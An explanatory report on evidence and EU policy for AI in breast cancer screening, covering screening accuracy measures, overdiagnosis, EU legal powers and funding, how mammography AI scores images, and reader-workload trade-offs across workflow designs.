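# AI in EU breast cancer screening: the evidence, and the policy that AI should support clinicians rather than replace them

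## How breast cancer screening works and how its errors are counted

The European Union wants artificial intelligence (AI) in cancer screening. *‘We need AI for health’ done in a European way* (Euronews, 2026) reports that European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said in her State of the Union address of 16 September 2026 that AI must never replace doctors. This raises the questions of what the evidence supports and what keeping that promise would require in screening for breast cancer, the cancer for which researchers have tested the software most thoroughly.

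Breast cancer screening means X-raying the breasts of women who have no symptoms, to find cancers early, when they are easier to treat. The X-ray image is called a mammogram. Europe had about 470,000 new cases of breast cancer and 120,000 deaths from it in 2022 (Cardoso, Ola and colleagues, 2025, *Breast cancer incidence, by stage at diagnosis, and mortality*). Many European countries run organised programmes, in which a public body invites every woman in a given age band at regular intervals. The alternative is opportunistic screening, where a woman has a mammogram because she or her doctor suggested it.

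### From invitation to diagnosis

The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* strongly recommend screening women aged 50 to 69 and suggest doing so every two years. They recommend screening less firmly for ages 45 to 49 and 70 to 74, and advise against it for ages 40 to 44. They prefer invitation letters that include an appointment time to letters alone. Average participation in the EU was about 56% in 2022, and in France it is below half, according to *Will AI reshape breast cancer screening?* in ESMO Daily Reporter, from the European Society for Medical Oncology.

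Details of the visit differ between countries. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes the German programme, which follows a binding national guideline. Staff take two images of each breast, one from above and one at a slant. After the woman goes home, two radiologists (doctors who specialise in medical images) judge her examination independently. This is double reading, the usual practice in European programmes. A reading is one human reader's judgement of one examination, and workload is the number of readings.

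Two readers will sometimes disagree. Calling back every woman whose mammogram either reader found suspicious would mean calling back many more healthy women, so programmes either ask a third reader to decide (arbitration) or have the two readers discuss the case until they agree (consensus). In Germany, a single suspicious reading triggers a consensus conference, attended by both readers and at least one head radiologist. About 12% of the examinations that Eisemann and colleagues studied went to such a conference.

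If the suspicion remains, the programme calls the woman back (recalls her) for further tests, which may include ultrasound, magnified X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging. The extra images often resolve the suspicion. If they don't, a doctor takes a small sample of tissue, called a biopsy, and a pathologist examines it for cancer cells. The German study included 201,079 women whose examinations both radiologists read without AI. Of every 1,000 of these women, 38 were recalled, 10 were recommended a biopsy and 6 were found to have cancer.

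Everyone else gets a clear result and is invited back two years later. Some of these women will notice a lump in the meantime. A breast cancer that doctors diagnose after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer.

### Counting errors among 10,000 women

Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 women attend screening and 70 of them have breast cancer. The programme finds 52 of those cancers, and the other 18 are diagnosed later as interval cancers. It also recalls 150 women who do not have cancer, and these recalls are false positives.

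| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 52 | 150 | 202 |
| Not recalled | 18 | 9,780 | 9,798 |
| Total | 70 | 9,930 | 10,000 |

All the usual measures come out of this table.

- Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whom screening identifies: 52 of 70, or 74%.
- Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly clears: 9,780 of 9,930, or 98.5%.
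- The positive predictive value of recall is the share of recalled women who turn out to have cancer: 52 of 202, or 26%.
- The cancer detection rate is the number of cancers found at screening per 1,000 women screened, here 5.2.

The remaining two measures are the interval cancer rate, here 1.8 per 1,000, and the recall rate, here 2.0%. Real programmes can have very similar figures. MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, compared AI-supported screening with ordinary double reading. For the double-reading arm, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 73.8%, a specificity of 98.5% and 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* (Altobelli, Angeletti and colleagues, 2025) reports a recall rate of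 2.0% and a positive predictive value of 24.8% from an earlier analysis of the same arm.

Even with an excellent specificity of 98.5%, about three recalls in four are false alarms, because healthy women outnumber women with cancer by about 140 to one. Among 10,000 women screened, readers wrongly recall 1.5% of the 9,930 healthy women, or about 150, and correctly recall 74% of the 70 women with cancer, or about 52. Higher sensitivity would not change this much. If readers caught all 70 cancers and still recalled 150 healthy women, only 32% of recalls would be correct. The proportion of women who have cancer has a much larger effect. If 700 of the 10,000 women had cancer and the readers made errors at the same rates, they would find about 520 cancers and raise about 140 false alarms, so nearly four recalls in five would be correct. Screening therefore has a low positive predictive value because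 it looks for a rare condition in healthy people.

The share of recalls that find a cancer is lowest at a woman's first screening. Without AI, the German programme recalled about 97 in 1,000 first-time participants and found cancer in about 8 of them, or one recall in twelve. At later screenings it recalled about 26 in 1,000 and found cancer in about 5, or one in five. This is probably in large part because radiologists have no earlier images for comparison at a first visit.

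Double reading of 10,000 women's mammograms takes 20,000 readings, and in the example only 140 of those concern a woman with cancer. The European guidelines suggest that a reader should judge between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, so this is a year's work for about two to six people, most of it spent on normal images. Developers of AI triage, in which software helps decide how many humans read each examination, hope to reduce this workload.

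The 70 in the table is uncertain because nobody knows how many of the women have cancer on the day of the X-ray. Researchers add the cancers found at screening to the interval cancers that appear afterwards, and treat the sum as the total. Measured sensitivity therefore depends on how long they follow the women. This method also counts every interval cancer as a miss. Some of these tumours are visible on the earlier images in hindsight, but others may have grown too fast for any reader to catch.

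An evidence review for the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) pooled three studies and found sensitivity of 83% with double reading and 75% with single reading, and specificity of 96% and 95%, respectively. These specificity figures are lower than the Swedish ones because programmes differ so much in how readily they recall women. A wider set of cohort studies suggested that, per 100,000 mammograms, double reading finds 37 more cancers than single reading and leaves 48 fewer interval cancers. The three accuracy studies imply fewer false positives with double reading, while the cohort studies imply 443 more per 100,000, with a margin of error that includes no difference.

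The three accuracy studies also used X-ray film, which most European programmes have since replaced with digital images. The expert panel suggested double reading but split over the size of the benefit, with ten votes for "small", nine for "moderate" and one abstention. The evidence for double reading, the human standard that AI software has to match, is of only moderate certainty.

### Why finding more cancers is not the same as saving more lives

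Suppose that a new way of reading mammograms finds 62 cancers instead of 52 among the same 10,000 women, with no more false alarms. How much the women benefit depends on which ten extra cancers it finds. They might be cancers that would otherwise have appeared within two years as interval cancers, slow cancers that the next screening would have found at a stage when treatment works just as well, or cancers that would never have harmed the woman. The table, again illustrative, gives the figures that a study would record in each case.

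| The ten extra cancers | Detection rate per 1,000 | Interval cancers per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original example) | 5.2 | 1.8 | 74% |
| Would have become interval cancers | 6.2 | 0.8 | 89% |
| Would have waited safely for the next screening | 6.2 | 1.8 | 78% |
| Would never have caused harm | 6.2 | 1.8 | 78% |

The detection rate rises by the same amount in every case, so it cannot distinguish a large benefit from none. Sensitivity rises even when all ten extra cancers are harmless, because each counts as a cancer correctly found. Only the interval cancer rate distinguishes the useful case from the others, which is why the Swedish trial made it the main outcome. The last two rows look identical, and researchers can tell them apart only later, because subsequent rounds will find fewer cancers if screening has merely brought diagnoses forward.

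The harmless cancers in the last row are cases of overdiagnosis, which means finding a cancer that would never have caused harm in the woman's lifetime, either because it grows too slowly to matter or because she dies of something else first. Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, in which further tests find no cancer. The European Commission (2016) describes overdiagnosed tumours as cancers that pathological testing has confirmed but that would not have come to medical attention without screening. Since no one can tell at the time which cancers are harmless, doctors offer treatment to every woman diagnosed.

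Many of the suspected cases are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts. DCIS made up 19% of the cancers that Norway's programme found at screening but only 5 to 7% of its interval cancers, according to *Quality‐adjusted life years in the presence and absence of organized mammographic screening* (Groeneweg, van Ravesteyn and colleagues, 2025). The gap is consistent with screening finding a good deal of disease that rarely causes symptoms. It does not show how much of that disease is harmless, because some DCIS would have become invasive cancer, and finding those cases early would have been a benefit.

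Researchers can only estimate overdiagnosis across a population. Poelhekken, Greuter and colleagues (2025), in *Overdiagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ by grade and definition*, count it as the excess of DCIS cases in a screened population over an unscreened one. This excess depends on the length of follow-up, because in the early years it includes cancers that unscreened women have but don't yet know about. In a model of Dutch screening, *Influence of follow-up, screening age, interval, and compliance on overdiagnosis* puts the overdiagnosed share of DCIS at 27.0% after two years of follow-up and 19.6% after 25. Estimates also vary with age. For breast cancers of all kinds, *Extending the Age Range in Mammography Screening* cites an estimate of up to 19% among women of 70 and over, and a median of 14% across studies of women under 50. These figures are rough, and a single percentage for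 overdiagnosis is hard to interpret without knowing how long the researchers followed the women.

### Deaths prevented and the price of a false alarm

The best evidence that screening prevents deaths comes from randomised trials run more than 30 years ago. According to Cardoso and colleagues, pooled analyses of these trials found about 20% fewer breast cancer deaths over 13 years among women invited to screening. *The screening value of mammography for breast cancer*, an overview of 28 systematic reviews, lists pooled results ranging from a halving of breast cancer deaths to no effect. For women aged 50 to 69, ten trials together give a reduction of 23%.

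In a more recent observational study, *Breast cancer mortality among women who have attended BreastScreen Norway, 1996–2023*, Moshina, Gjesvik and colleagues (2026) followed almost 1.2 million invited women for up to 27 years. Breast cancer killed 28 per 100,000 a year among those who attended at least once and 51 per 100,000 among those who never did. This difference can't simply be credited to screening, because women who attend tend to be healthier and better educated to begin with (self-selection bias). The researchers estimated that breast cancer deaths were 29% to 51% lower among women who attended, depending mostly on how they corrected for this bias.

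These percentages are larger than the 20% from the trials partly because they describe women who attended screening, while the trials counted everyone invited. Treatment also affects mortality, which makes the effect of screening harder to isolate. In the 21 European countries that Cardoso and colleagues compared, breast cancer mortality fell by up to about 3% a year after screening began, but in some countries that started late it was already falling by as much as 2.5% a year. The stage of cancers at diagnosis is somewhat more direct evidence for screening. After programmes started, registries recorded many more in situ and stage I (early) cancers, while stage IV cancers, which have spread to distant organs, declined or held steady in most countries. Overdiagnosis could explain a rise in early cancers alone, but it less easily explains a fall in late ones, although better diagnosis and greater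 awareness may have contributed to that fall.

The absolute effect is small for any one woman. Breast cancer kills about 0.5 in 1,000 women aged 50 to 69 in the EU each year, according to the European Commission's 2019 review, so a reduction of one fifth would prevent about one death a year among 10,000 women. A trial comparing deaths under two ways of reading mammograms would have to be enormous and take many years. The review found no mortality estimates even for double reading compared with single reading.

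False alarms are far more common. Groeneweg and colleagues calculate that 100,000 Norwegian women would have about 14,700 false positives between the ages of 50 and 69, or roughly one for every seven women. Most don't lead to anything invasive. In the German control group, only about a quarter of recalled women were advised to have a biopsy, and six in ten of those biopsies found cancer. The harm is mainly worry. The Norwegian model assumes that a false alarm slightly lowers quality of life for three years after the recall, which adds up to a loss of about two weeks of healthy life. Overdiagnosis does more harm because the woman has surgery, and often drugs or radiotherapy, that she didn't need. In the model, the resulting loss is 8 to 16 times that from a false alarm, depending on the treatment.

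Groeneweg and colleagues weighed the benefits of screening against its harms in quality-adjusted life years, a unit that counts a year in poor health as less than a full year. If screening reduces breast cancer deaths by 40% at the ages when it works best, and 15% of screen-detected cancers are overdiagnosed, 100,000 women gain 7,444 such years. With a 20% reduction and 50% overdiagnosed, they still gain 2,446. An earlier Norwegian study had found a net loss. In the newer model, the result depended most on the assumed mortality reduction.

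## What the EU has committed to and what it can decide

Von der Leyen made her promise about doctors in the State of the Union address, in which the Commission President sets out the year's priorities to the European Parliament. The speech originates in a 2010 agreement between the two institutions and the EU Treaties do not require it, according to the Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). The promise has no legal force. To act on it, the Commission has to propose a law, spend money or persuade national governments.

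Press accounts word the promise differently. Euronews refers to replacing doctors, while *Von der Leyen* (2026), from the Spanish health news outlet Redacción Médica, describes a model that extends what professionals can do without replacing their clinical judgement. In Romania, *Ursula von der Leyen spune că poziția Europei față de AI este* (Ciobanu, 2026) quotes in its headline a rhetorical question about whether von der Leyen wants her doctor to be a robot.

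The difference in wording matters for mammograms. A programme could drop the second reading of low-risk examinations without dismissing any radiologists. It would not have replaced doctors in the ordinary sense, but it would have replaced one doctor's judgement on each of those examinations.

In *State of the Union 2026* (2026), a list of initiatives published alongside the speech, the European Commission promises "game changing initiatives" in November for sectors where industrial AI has great potential and Europe has the data: health, transport, agri-food, advanced manufacturing, and defence and space. It plans to invite member states, members of the European Parliament, industry and entrepreneurs to join. The list gives no budget or legal form for these initiatives.

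The European Commission treats healthcare, like manufacturing, as a strategic sector in both the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for the European economy, and the AI Continent Action Plan. In its overview of AI in health, the Commission expects AI to bring better results for patients, more affordable health systems and a more competitive economy. One reason for this economic approach is that the EU has much stronger powers over markets and products than over medical care.

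### What the Treaties allow

Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union makes member states responsible for their health policy and for organising and delivering medical care, including how they allocate resources. The EU may complement their work in three main ways.

- It can pay for programmes against major diseases, but it cannot use this power to harmonise national health laws.
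- The Council, where national ministers meet, can adopt recommendations on a proposal from the Commission. These do not bind anyone.
- It can set binding standards of quality and safety for medicines and medical devices.

The third power is the strongest, and it covers software that reads mammograms because EU law treats such software as a medical device. The manufacturer must show that the software meets EU requirements, which for diagnostic software normally involves an independent certification body. The manufacturer can then sell it in every member state. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds requirements for human oversight.

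A regional screening programme can decline to buy an AI product without breaking EU law, even if the product is certified, the Commission has paid for a successful pilot and European guidelines favour its use. The Commission also could not order a programme to keep its second reader, because no EU law requires two radiologists to read each mammogram. It can regulate what the software must do and how people must be able to supervise it, but national or regional authorities decide how many radiologists read each mammogram.

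In several countries, even the national government does not decide alone. Regions run health services in Sweden, Italy and Spain. In Germany, a joint committee of doctors, hospitals and health insurers writes the rules for the screening programme.

### The cancer plan and its screening target

The Commission presented Europe's Beating Cancer Plan in February 2021 and put its funding at €4 billion. About €1.25 billion was to come from the EU's health programme, EU4Health, up to €2 billion from its research programme, Horizon Europe, and the rest from its education and digital programmes. The sum is large for EU health policy, but over the seven years of the EU budget it comes to less than €600 million a year, while health systems in the EU spend well over €1.5 trillion a year.

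In the plan, the Commission set a target of offering breast, cervical and colorectal cancer screening to 90% of eligible people by 2025. A country could meet the target for breast screening by inviting 90% of eligible women, but if 60% of those invited attended, only 54% of eligible women would be screened. AI that reads mammograms does not directly help women who don't attend.

The Council followed in December 2022 with a recommendation on cancer screening that replaced one from 2003. For breast cancer, ministers adopted the age limits in the Commission's guidelines. They also extended the EU's advice to lung, prostate and, in some places, stomach cancer.

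These ambitions would give radiologists more work. Widening the age band from 50–69 to 45–74 adds ten birth years to the existing twenty, so a programme would invite roughly 50% more women. At the workload the guidelines suggest for each reader, double reading for every additional million women a year would require about 180 to 570 readers. Lung screening also needs radiologists. The EU has encouraged countries to do more screening but has no power to supply the staff, which helps to explain its interest in software that could reduce the number of readings.

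Funding for all this is uncertain after 2027, when the current EU budget ends. In February 2026 the European Parliament called on the Commission and member states to renew their commitment to carrying out the cancer plan in full under the next long-term budget, according to the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on World Cancer Day* (2026). The Commission has proposed merging health spending into a new competitiveness fund in that budget.

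The Brussels Times' *EU launches €4b cancer push, aims for equal access to care* (2026) gives the same €4 billion figure as the funding announced in 2021, so adding the two together would be unwise. In the speech it covers, von der Leyen said that inequalities persist in early detection and treatment, and that care should not depend on where people live, what they earn or how long they went to school.

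### The network of AI-powered screening centres

In a speech in Turin on 3 October 2025, von der Leyen announced an AI-based "European network of advanced screening centres". She presented it as a way to offer advanced care and shorten waiting times. Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces creation of future European medical network* (2025) reported that the details and funding were still unclear.

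The network became part of the Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission adopted a few days later to speed up the use of AI in industry and public services. The Commission said it would mobilise about €1 billion for the whole strategy, largely from existing programmes. The CEO of the European Cancer Organisation, a federation of cancer professionals, notes in *From Our CEO* that healthcare is the first sector highlighted in the strategy. The Commission intended to begin with several centres where AI would support earlier and more accurate detection, especially of cancer and cardiovascular disease, and to link them to European health data.

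About 270 organisations had joined the network after the first call, and the Commission wants it to reach all member states by the end of 2029. The membership figure measures interest, not how many women have had their mammograms read with AI or whether members have changed how they work. For breast screening, a more useful measure of progress would be the number of programmes that use AI routinely and publish their recall and interval cancer rates.

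Two smaller measures are closer to daily practice. COMPASS-AI, a Commission initiative to help health services introduce AI safely, is meant to bring experts together and produce guidance on deployment. Cancer care is among its first subjects. The Commission has also earmarked €9 million for pilots of AI in medical imaging. Divided equally among the 27 member states, that would be about €330,000 each, enough to test software in some hospitals but far too little to use it throughout a national programme.

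Pilots still help with the initial cost of adopting AI. A hospital that buys reading software has to connect it to its image archive, check that it works with its own X-ray machines, train its readers and monitor the results. It pays for this work before the software can save any readings, and a small programme may be unable to afford it alone. EU money can cover these initial costs, but the programme must then pay the running costs from its own budget.

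### Images and health records

The Commission probably has more to contribute on data, because no single programme finds enough cancers to test software on every group of women and every make of mammography machine. A programme that finds six cancers per 1,000 women must screen 100,000 women to find 600, and far fewer of those will occur in any one small group, such as women under 50 with dense breasts.

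Cancer Image Europe is the EU's shared infrastructure for cancer images. A consortium called EUCAIM has been building it since January 2023 with a budget of about €36 million, half of it from the EU. Much of the data stays with the hospitals and research centres that hold it, which describe their collections in a common catalogue. Researchers apply for access, and for some collections they can send an algorithm to the data instead of copying the images to a central store. This makes it easier for hospitals to take part while keeping control of patients' images. Another EU data project, BreastSCan, focuses on breast screening.

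Unlike the projects, the European Health Data Space is binding law. The regulation entered into force in March 2025, and most of its rules on reusing health data for research apply from March 2029. Each member state must set up a body that decides on requests for data. Researchers and companies with a permit work on the data in a secure computing environment and may take out only anonymous results. The permitted purposes include training and testing algorithms, and patients can opt out of having their data reused.

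According to The Brussels Times, von der Leyen believes such sharing would improve the understanding and treatment of cancer while keeping high standards of privacy. For mammography, the benefit depends on linking images to later diagnoses, because interval cancers are often recorded in a cancer registry, separate from the image archive. If the new bodies make this link routine, screening programmes could compare interval cancers before and after adopting AI without setting up a new study each time. Until 2029, programmes will mostly have to rely on national arrangements.

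### Guidelines and national decisions

The European Commission Initiative on Breast Cancer produces the European guidelines and can influence programmes directly, because many look to it when they set their rules. Its expert panel grades each recommendation as strong or conditional and separately rates the certainty of the evidence. A strong recommendation means that most programmes should follow it. A conditional one means that the balance of benefit and harm is close or uncertain enough that programmes could reasonably reach different decisions. The panel's recommendation to use double reading is conditional.

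The panel appears to favour using AI to support two human readers rather than to replace one of them, but only conditionally. If so, its position is close to von der Leyen's, though programmes remain free to replace one reader with AI.

Some screening programmes in the EU have already introduced AI. The Capital Region of Denmark, which includes Copenhagen, did so in late 2021 and has one radiologist instead of two read the examinations that the software scores as low-risk. Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm went further in 2023 and replaced one of its two readers with AI. Several Hungarian breast centres have used AI software as an additional check on their radiologists. In Germany, the study by Eisemann and colleagues covered twelve screening sites where radiologists could choose whether to use AI, but the national rule still required two human readers.

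Copenhagen, Stockholm and Germany adopted AI before the Apply AI Strategy existed. In Copenhagen and Stockholm, it took over some readings that a doctor would otherwise have done, but in Germany it took over none.

A report by the European office of the World Health Organization, summarised in UNRIC's *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, found that most of the 27 EU member states already use AI tools in clinical settings, and that all 27 see better patient care as a reason to develop them. The finding covers every kind of clinical tool, so it is little evidence of how many countries use AI to read screening mammograms.

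## How AI scores a mammogram and changes who reads it

Copenhagen, one Stockholm hospital and the German study sites all use software that scores how suspicious each mammogram looks, but they use the scores differently. A programme's gains and losses therefore depend on both the software's accuracy and the rule linking the scores to the people who read the images.

### From image to risk score

The software is a neural network, a program that uses millions of adjustable numbers to turn an image into a score. Engineers train it on mammograms whose outcome they already know, comparing each score with the outcome and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce the error. They do not write rules describing what a tumour looks like. After many rounds, images that contain cancer tend to score high and healthy ones low. Most mammography systems use a convolutional network, which passes small filters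 over the whole image. The first layers of filters respond to edges and bright dots, and later layers respond to combinations of these, such as a cluster of dots or a mass with lines radiating from it.

The result depends heavily on the outcomes engineers supply. A biopsy can confirm a cancer, but a mammogram that radiologists cleared may still contain one. Vara, the German company whose software Eisemann and colleagues studied, used women's later screenings to check the images labelled normal. Its dataset held more than two million images, and radiologists outlined findings on over 200,000 of them.

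The Swedish trial MASAI used Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report that the company developed Transpara with more than 200,000 examinations from over ten countries. The cancers marked in that database include some that were visible on earlier mammograms but that radiologists missed. Without such cases, a network would mostly learn to reproduce radiologists' judgements, including their mistakes.

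For a new examination, Transpara works in four steps.

1. It marks areas on each image that resemble cancer, either specks of calcium (calcifications) or lumps and distortions in the soft tissue.
2. It gives each marked area a score of up to 98.
3. It takes the highest of these as the score for the whole examination. A woman with areas scoring 81 and 30 gets the same result as a woman with a single area scoring 81.
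4. It converts that figure to a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 7 count as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as high.

ScreenPoint calibrated the final scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations should fall on each number, according to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*. Vara's software instead combines the scores of the individual images, and of any earlier mammograms the woman has had, into one figure between 0 and 1.

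The ten-point scale ranks examinations and does not give a probability, so a score of 7 does not mean a 70% chance of cancer. Among women in the AI arm of MASAI, the risk rose steeply at the top of the scale.

| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72 |

Even among women with a score of 10, radiologists found no cancer in 13 out of 14. The low figures for the other bands need some caution, because the radiologists knew the scores and only one of them read each examination below 10. The table also leaves out cancers that everyone missed. Lång and colleagues cite retrospective studies in which this software scored 87% to 90% of screen-detected cancers at 10, but gave that score to only 45% of the examinations that preceded interval cancers.

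Calibration also varies with the women screened and the equipment used. In MASAI, only 7.2% of examinations scored 10, and 21% scored 1. *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms* reports that 10.6% of Australian women attending their first screening scored 10. That study excluded 296 of 7,829 examinations because the software could not score them for technical reasons. Any programme design needs human readers for such cases.

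AI systems score how suspicious a mammogram is and mark the suspicious areas, but they don't give a reason. *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026) covers 120 Norwegian examinations that two AI systems had both ranked in their top 5%, although the women had no cancer in the following years. About 70% of the marks were on calcifications alone. Two radiologists rated 93% of the examinations as plainly negative in the half they reviewed alongside the woman's earlier mammograms, and 58% in the half they reviewed without them. Calcifications that have not changed for years are usually harmless, and a radiologist needs earlier mammograms to see whether they have changed.

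Transpara 1.7.1 does not use earlier mammograms, according to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*. Adding them may help software less than it helps people. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms in which a commercial system was about equally accurate with and without earlier mammograms.

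### Why older computer-aided detection disappointed

In the late 1990s, US regulators approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on screening mammograms. Its engineers mostly chose the signs of possible cancer in advance, such as clustered specks or dense masses, and wrote programs to search for them. Radiologists looked again at the areas CAD marked. CAD could not reduce the number of readings, because US rules required radiologists to interpret the images before seeing the marks, according to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*.

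CAD produced far too many marks. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* reports a test with 120 examinations, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. The software placed an average of 2.8 marks on each examination and marked 73 of the 89 without cancer, or 82%. At that rate, it would mark about 8,100 of the 9,930 healthy women in the earlier example of 10,000, where 70 women have cancer. With the marks, 17 of the 19 radiologists identified more of the cancers, but all 19 recalled more women. Radiologists soon learn to ignore such marks, and in one study they rejected 97.4% of them.

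Results from ordinary clinics were worse than the test suggested. NEJM Clinician summarises a US study of 222,135 women at 43 sites, seven of which introduced CAD. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, which would mean about 300 extra false positives for every 10,000 women. Contemporary OB/GYN's *Computer aided detection reduces mammogram accuracy* reports that biopsies rose by 19.7% while cancer detection stayed the same.

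*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared more than 625,000 digital mammograms read by 271 radiologists. CAD again improved no measure of accuracy, according to Kaiser Permanente Washington Health Research Institute, which makes it harder to blame the earlier results on X-ray film or early versions of the software. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without. CAD may not have helped because it was weak at detecting tumours without calcifications. In Radiology Business, the radiologists Ajay Kohli and Saurabh Jha argue that it could also give inexperienced readers a false sense of security.

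CAD did better in a British trial. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it, among 31,057 women. The single reader found nearly as many cancers and recalled slightly more women. CAD may therefore have had some value as a substitute for a second reader, but not in the United States, where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram.

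Current AI still raises many false alarms. Martiniussen and colleagues found that if a programme treats the top 5% of scores as positive, nearly 90% of the flagged examinations show no cancer. But at that threshold the software flags one examination in twenty, whereas CAD in the 2003 test marked about four in five healthy examinations. Ranking examinations this sharply also lets a programme use fewer readings for those with low scores, which could not be done safely with CAD marks.

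### Five ways to use the score

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of AI in screening programmes and found a wide variety of workflows. Most of these workflows are versions or combinations of five designs.

| Design | What the software supplies | Decision rule | Readings per woman | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt for both readers | Marks and scores | Two radiologists decide, as before | 2.0 | Both follow the same wrong mark, or both relax where there is no mark |
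| Triage | A risk score | Two radiologists read high scores and one reads the rest | About 1.1 | The only reader misses a cancer with a low score |
| "Normal" tag plus warning | A tag on low scores and a warning on very high ones | Two radiologists decide, and the warning appears only if a reader clears the examination | 2.0 | A reader hurries through a tagged examination or dismisses a correct warning |
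| AI as second reader | A verdict, recall or clear | One radiologist also gives a verdict, and people settle disagreements | 1.0, plus arbitration | Disagreements swamp the arbitrators, or they overrule a correct AI verdict |
| Standalone reading of low-risk examinations | A decision to clear | Nobody reads the cleared examinations, and two radiologists read the rest | 0.8 if AI clears 60% | Nobody looks at a missed cancer until symptoms appear or the next screening |

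Showing AI marks to both readers weakens the reason for having two, even though it looks like the most cautious choice. Double reading works because two people make partly different mistakes. If both see the same marks before they decide, their mistakes may become more alike.

MASAI combined triage with prompts. One radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. Readers could see the score from the start, but the software showed its marks only for scores of 8 to 10, and only after the radiologist had looked at the images without them. The software also flagged the highest-scoring 1% or so of examinations, and readers had instructions to recall those women unless the flag was obviously a false alarm. The researchers showed the scores hoping that radiologists would be more alert with high-risk images and less inclined to recall women at low risk. Only readers with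 more than two years of experience could read alone.

The German design uses two networks. Vara tuned one to miss as few cancers as possible and used it to tag about 60% of examinations as normal. It tuned the other to avoid false alarms and used it to trigger a warning on about 1.5%. The radiologist reads the remaining examinations, nearly 40%, without advice from the software. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* describes the principle of using the software only where its score is clearly low or clearly high.

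The warning appears after the radiologist has formed an opinion, which protects their initial judgment from the influence a prompt can have. In the German study, the software identified 3,959 examinations for a warning in the AI group but displayed only 2,233 warnings, mostly because the radiologist had already found the other examinations suspicious. The "normal" tag lacks this protection because it appears in the worklist before anyone opens the images.

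When AI is the second reader, the rule for disagreements matters as much as the software. A programme could recall every woman flagged by either the AI or the radiologist. Sossavi and colleagues report that this rule raised recalls from 13.4% to as much as 25.4% in a Munich simulation. Most versions therefore send disagreements to another radiologist or a consensus meeting. Which reader the AI replaces also matters. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* simulated a Danish programme whose second readers were more experienced and more accurate than its first readers, so the researchers expected some cancers to be missed if AI replaced the second reader.

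de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, examined a more careful version in Aberdeen, Scotland. In their simulation, the AI counted as second reader only when it and the first radiologist agreed that a woman was clear. A second human read everything else.

The Aberdeen researchers also used AI live as a third reader, after two radiologists had finished. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the same approach in Germany, where a high AI score sends an examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist found it suspicious. Using AI this way can only increase the number of cancers found and the workload.

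Standalone reading saves the most labour. Yao and Chae describe a proposal, based on the Norwegian three-dimensional mammograms, for radiologists to read only the high-risk examinations. That would cut human reading by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Some researchers have also simulated software that automatically recalls women who score above a very high threshold. Errors in these recalls come to light quickly because a doctor does further tests, but no such check follows when the software clears a woman automatically.

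### Readings saved and work added

Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women and uses triage to assign one reader to 90% of examinations and two to the other 10%. Radiologists would make 9,000 readings of the first group and 2,000 of the second. The total of 11,000 is 45% fewer than the 20,000 needed for double reading.

Real workloads also include consensus cases and examinations that the software fails to score. In MASAI, one radiologist read 36,815 examinations. Two read the 2,875 that scored 10 and the 306 that the software failed to score, which makes 6,362 readings. The 1,584 consensus cases, each counted as two readings, added 3,168. The total was 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the double-reading arm. Leaving out the consensus cases in both arms would raise the reduction to about 46%.

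Using AI as the second reader halves the initial human reading work, but extra arbitration can offset much of that saving. Among the studies Sossavi and colleagues reviewed, arbitration fell by 21% in a Swedish study that ran this design alongside normal practice. In simulations, it rose by 270% with British and Hungarian mammograms and by 305% with Australian ones, from about 5% of examinations to about 20% in the Australian case.

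The number of readings alone does not show how much radiologist time this takes, because an arbitration and a recall take much longer than a reading. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) estimated radiologists' time in Norway's programme. It allowed one minute for a reading, five minutes for a consensus case with an average of 2.5 radiologists present, and an hour for each recalled woman. The first two allowances are generous, since readings took 41 seconds on average and consensus cases took just over two minutes.

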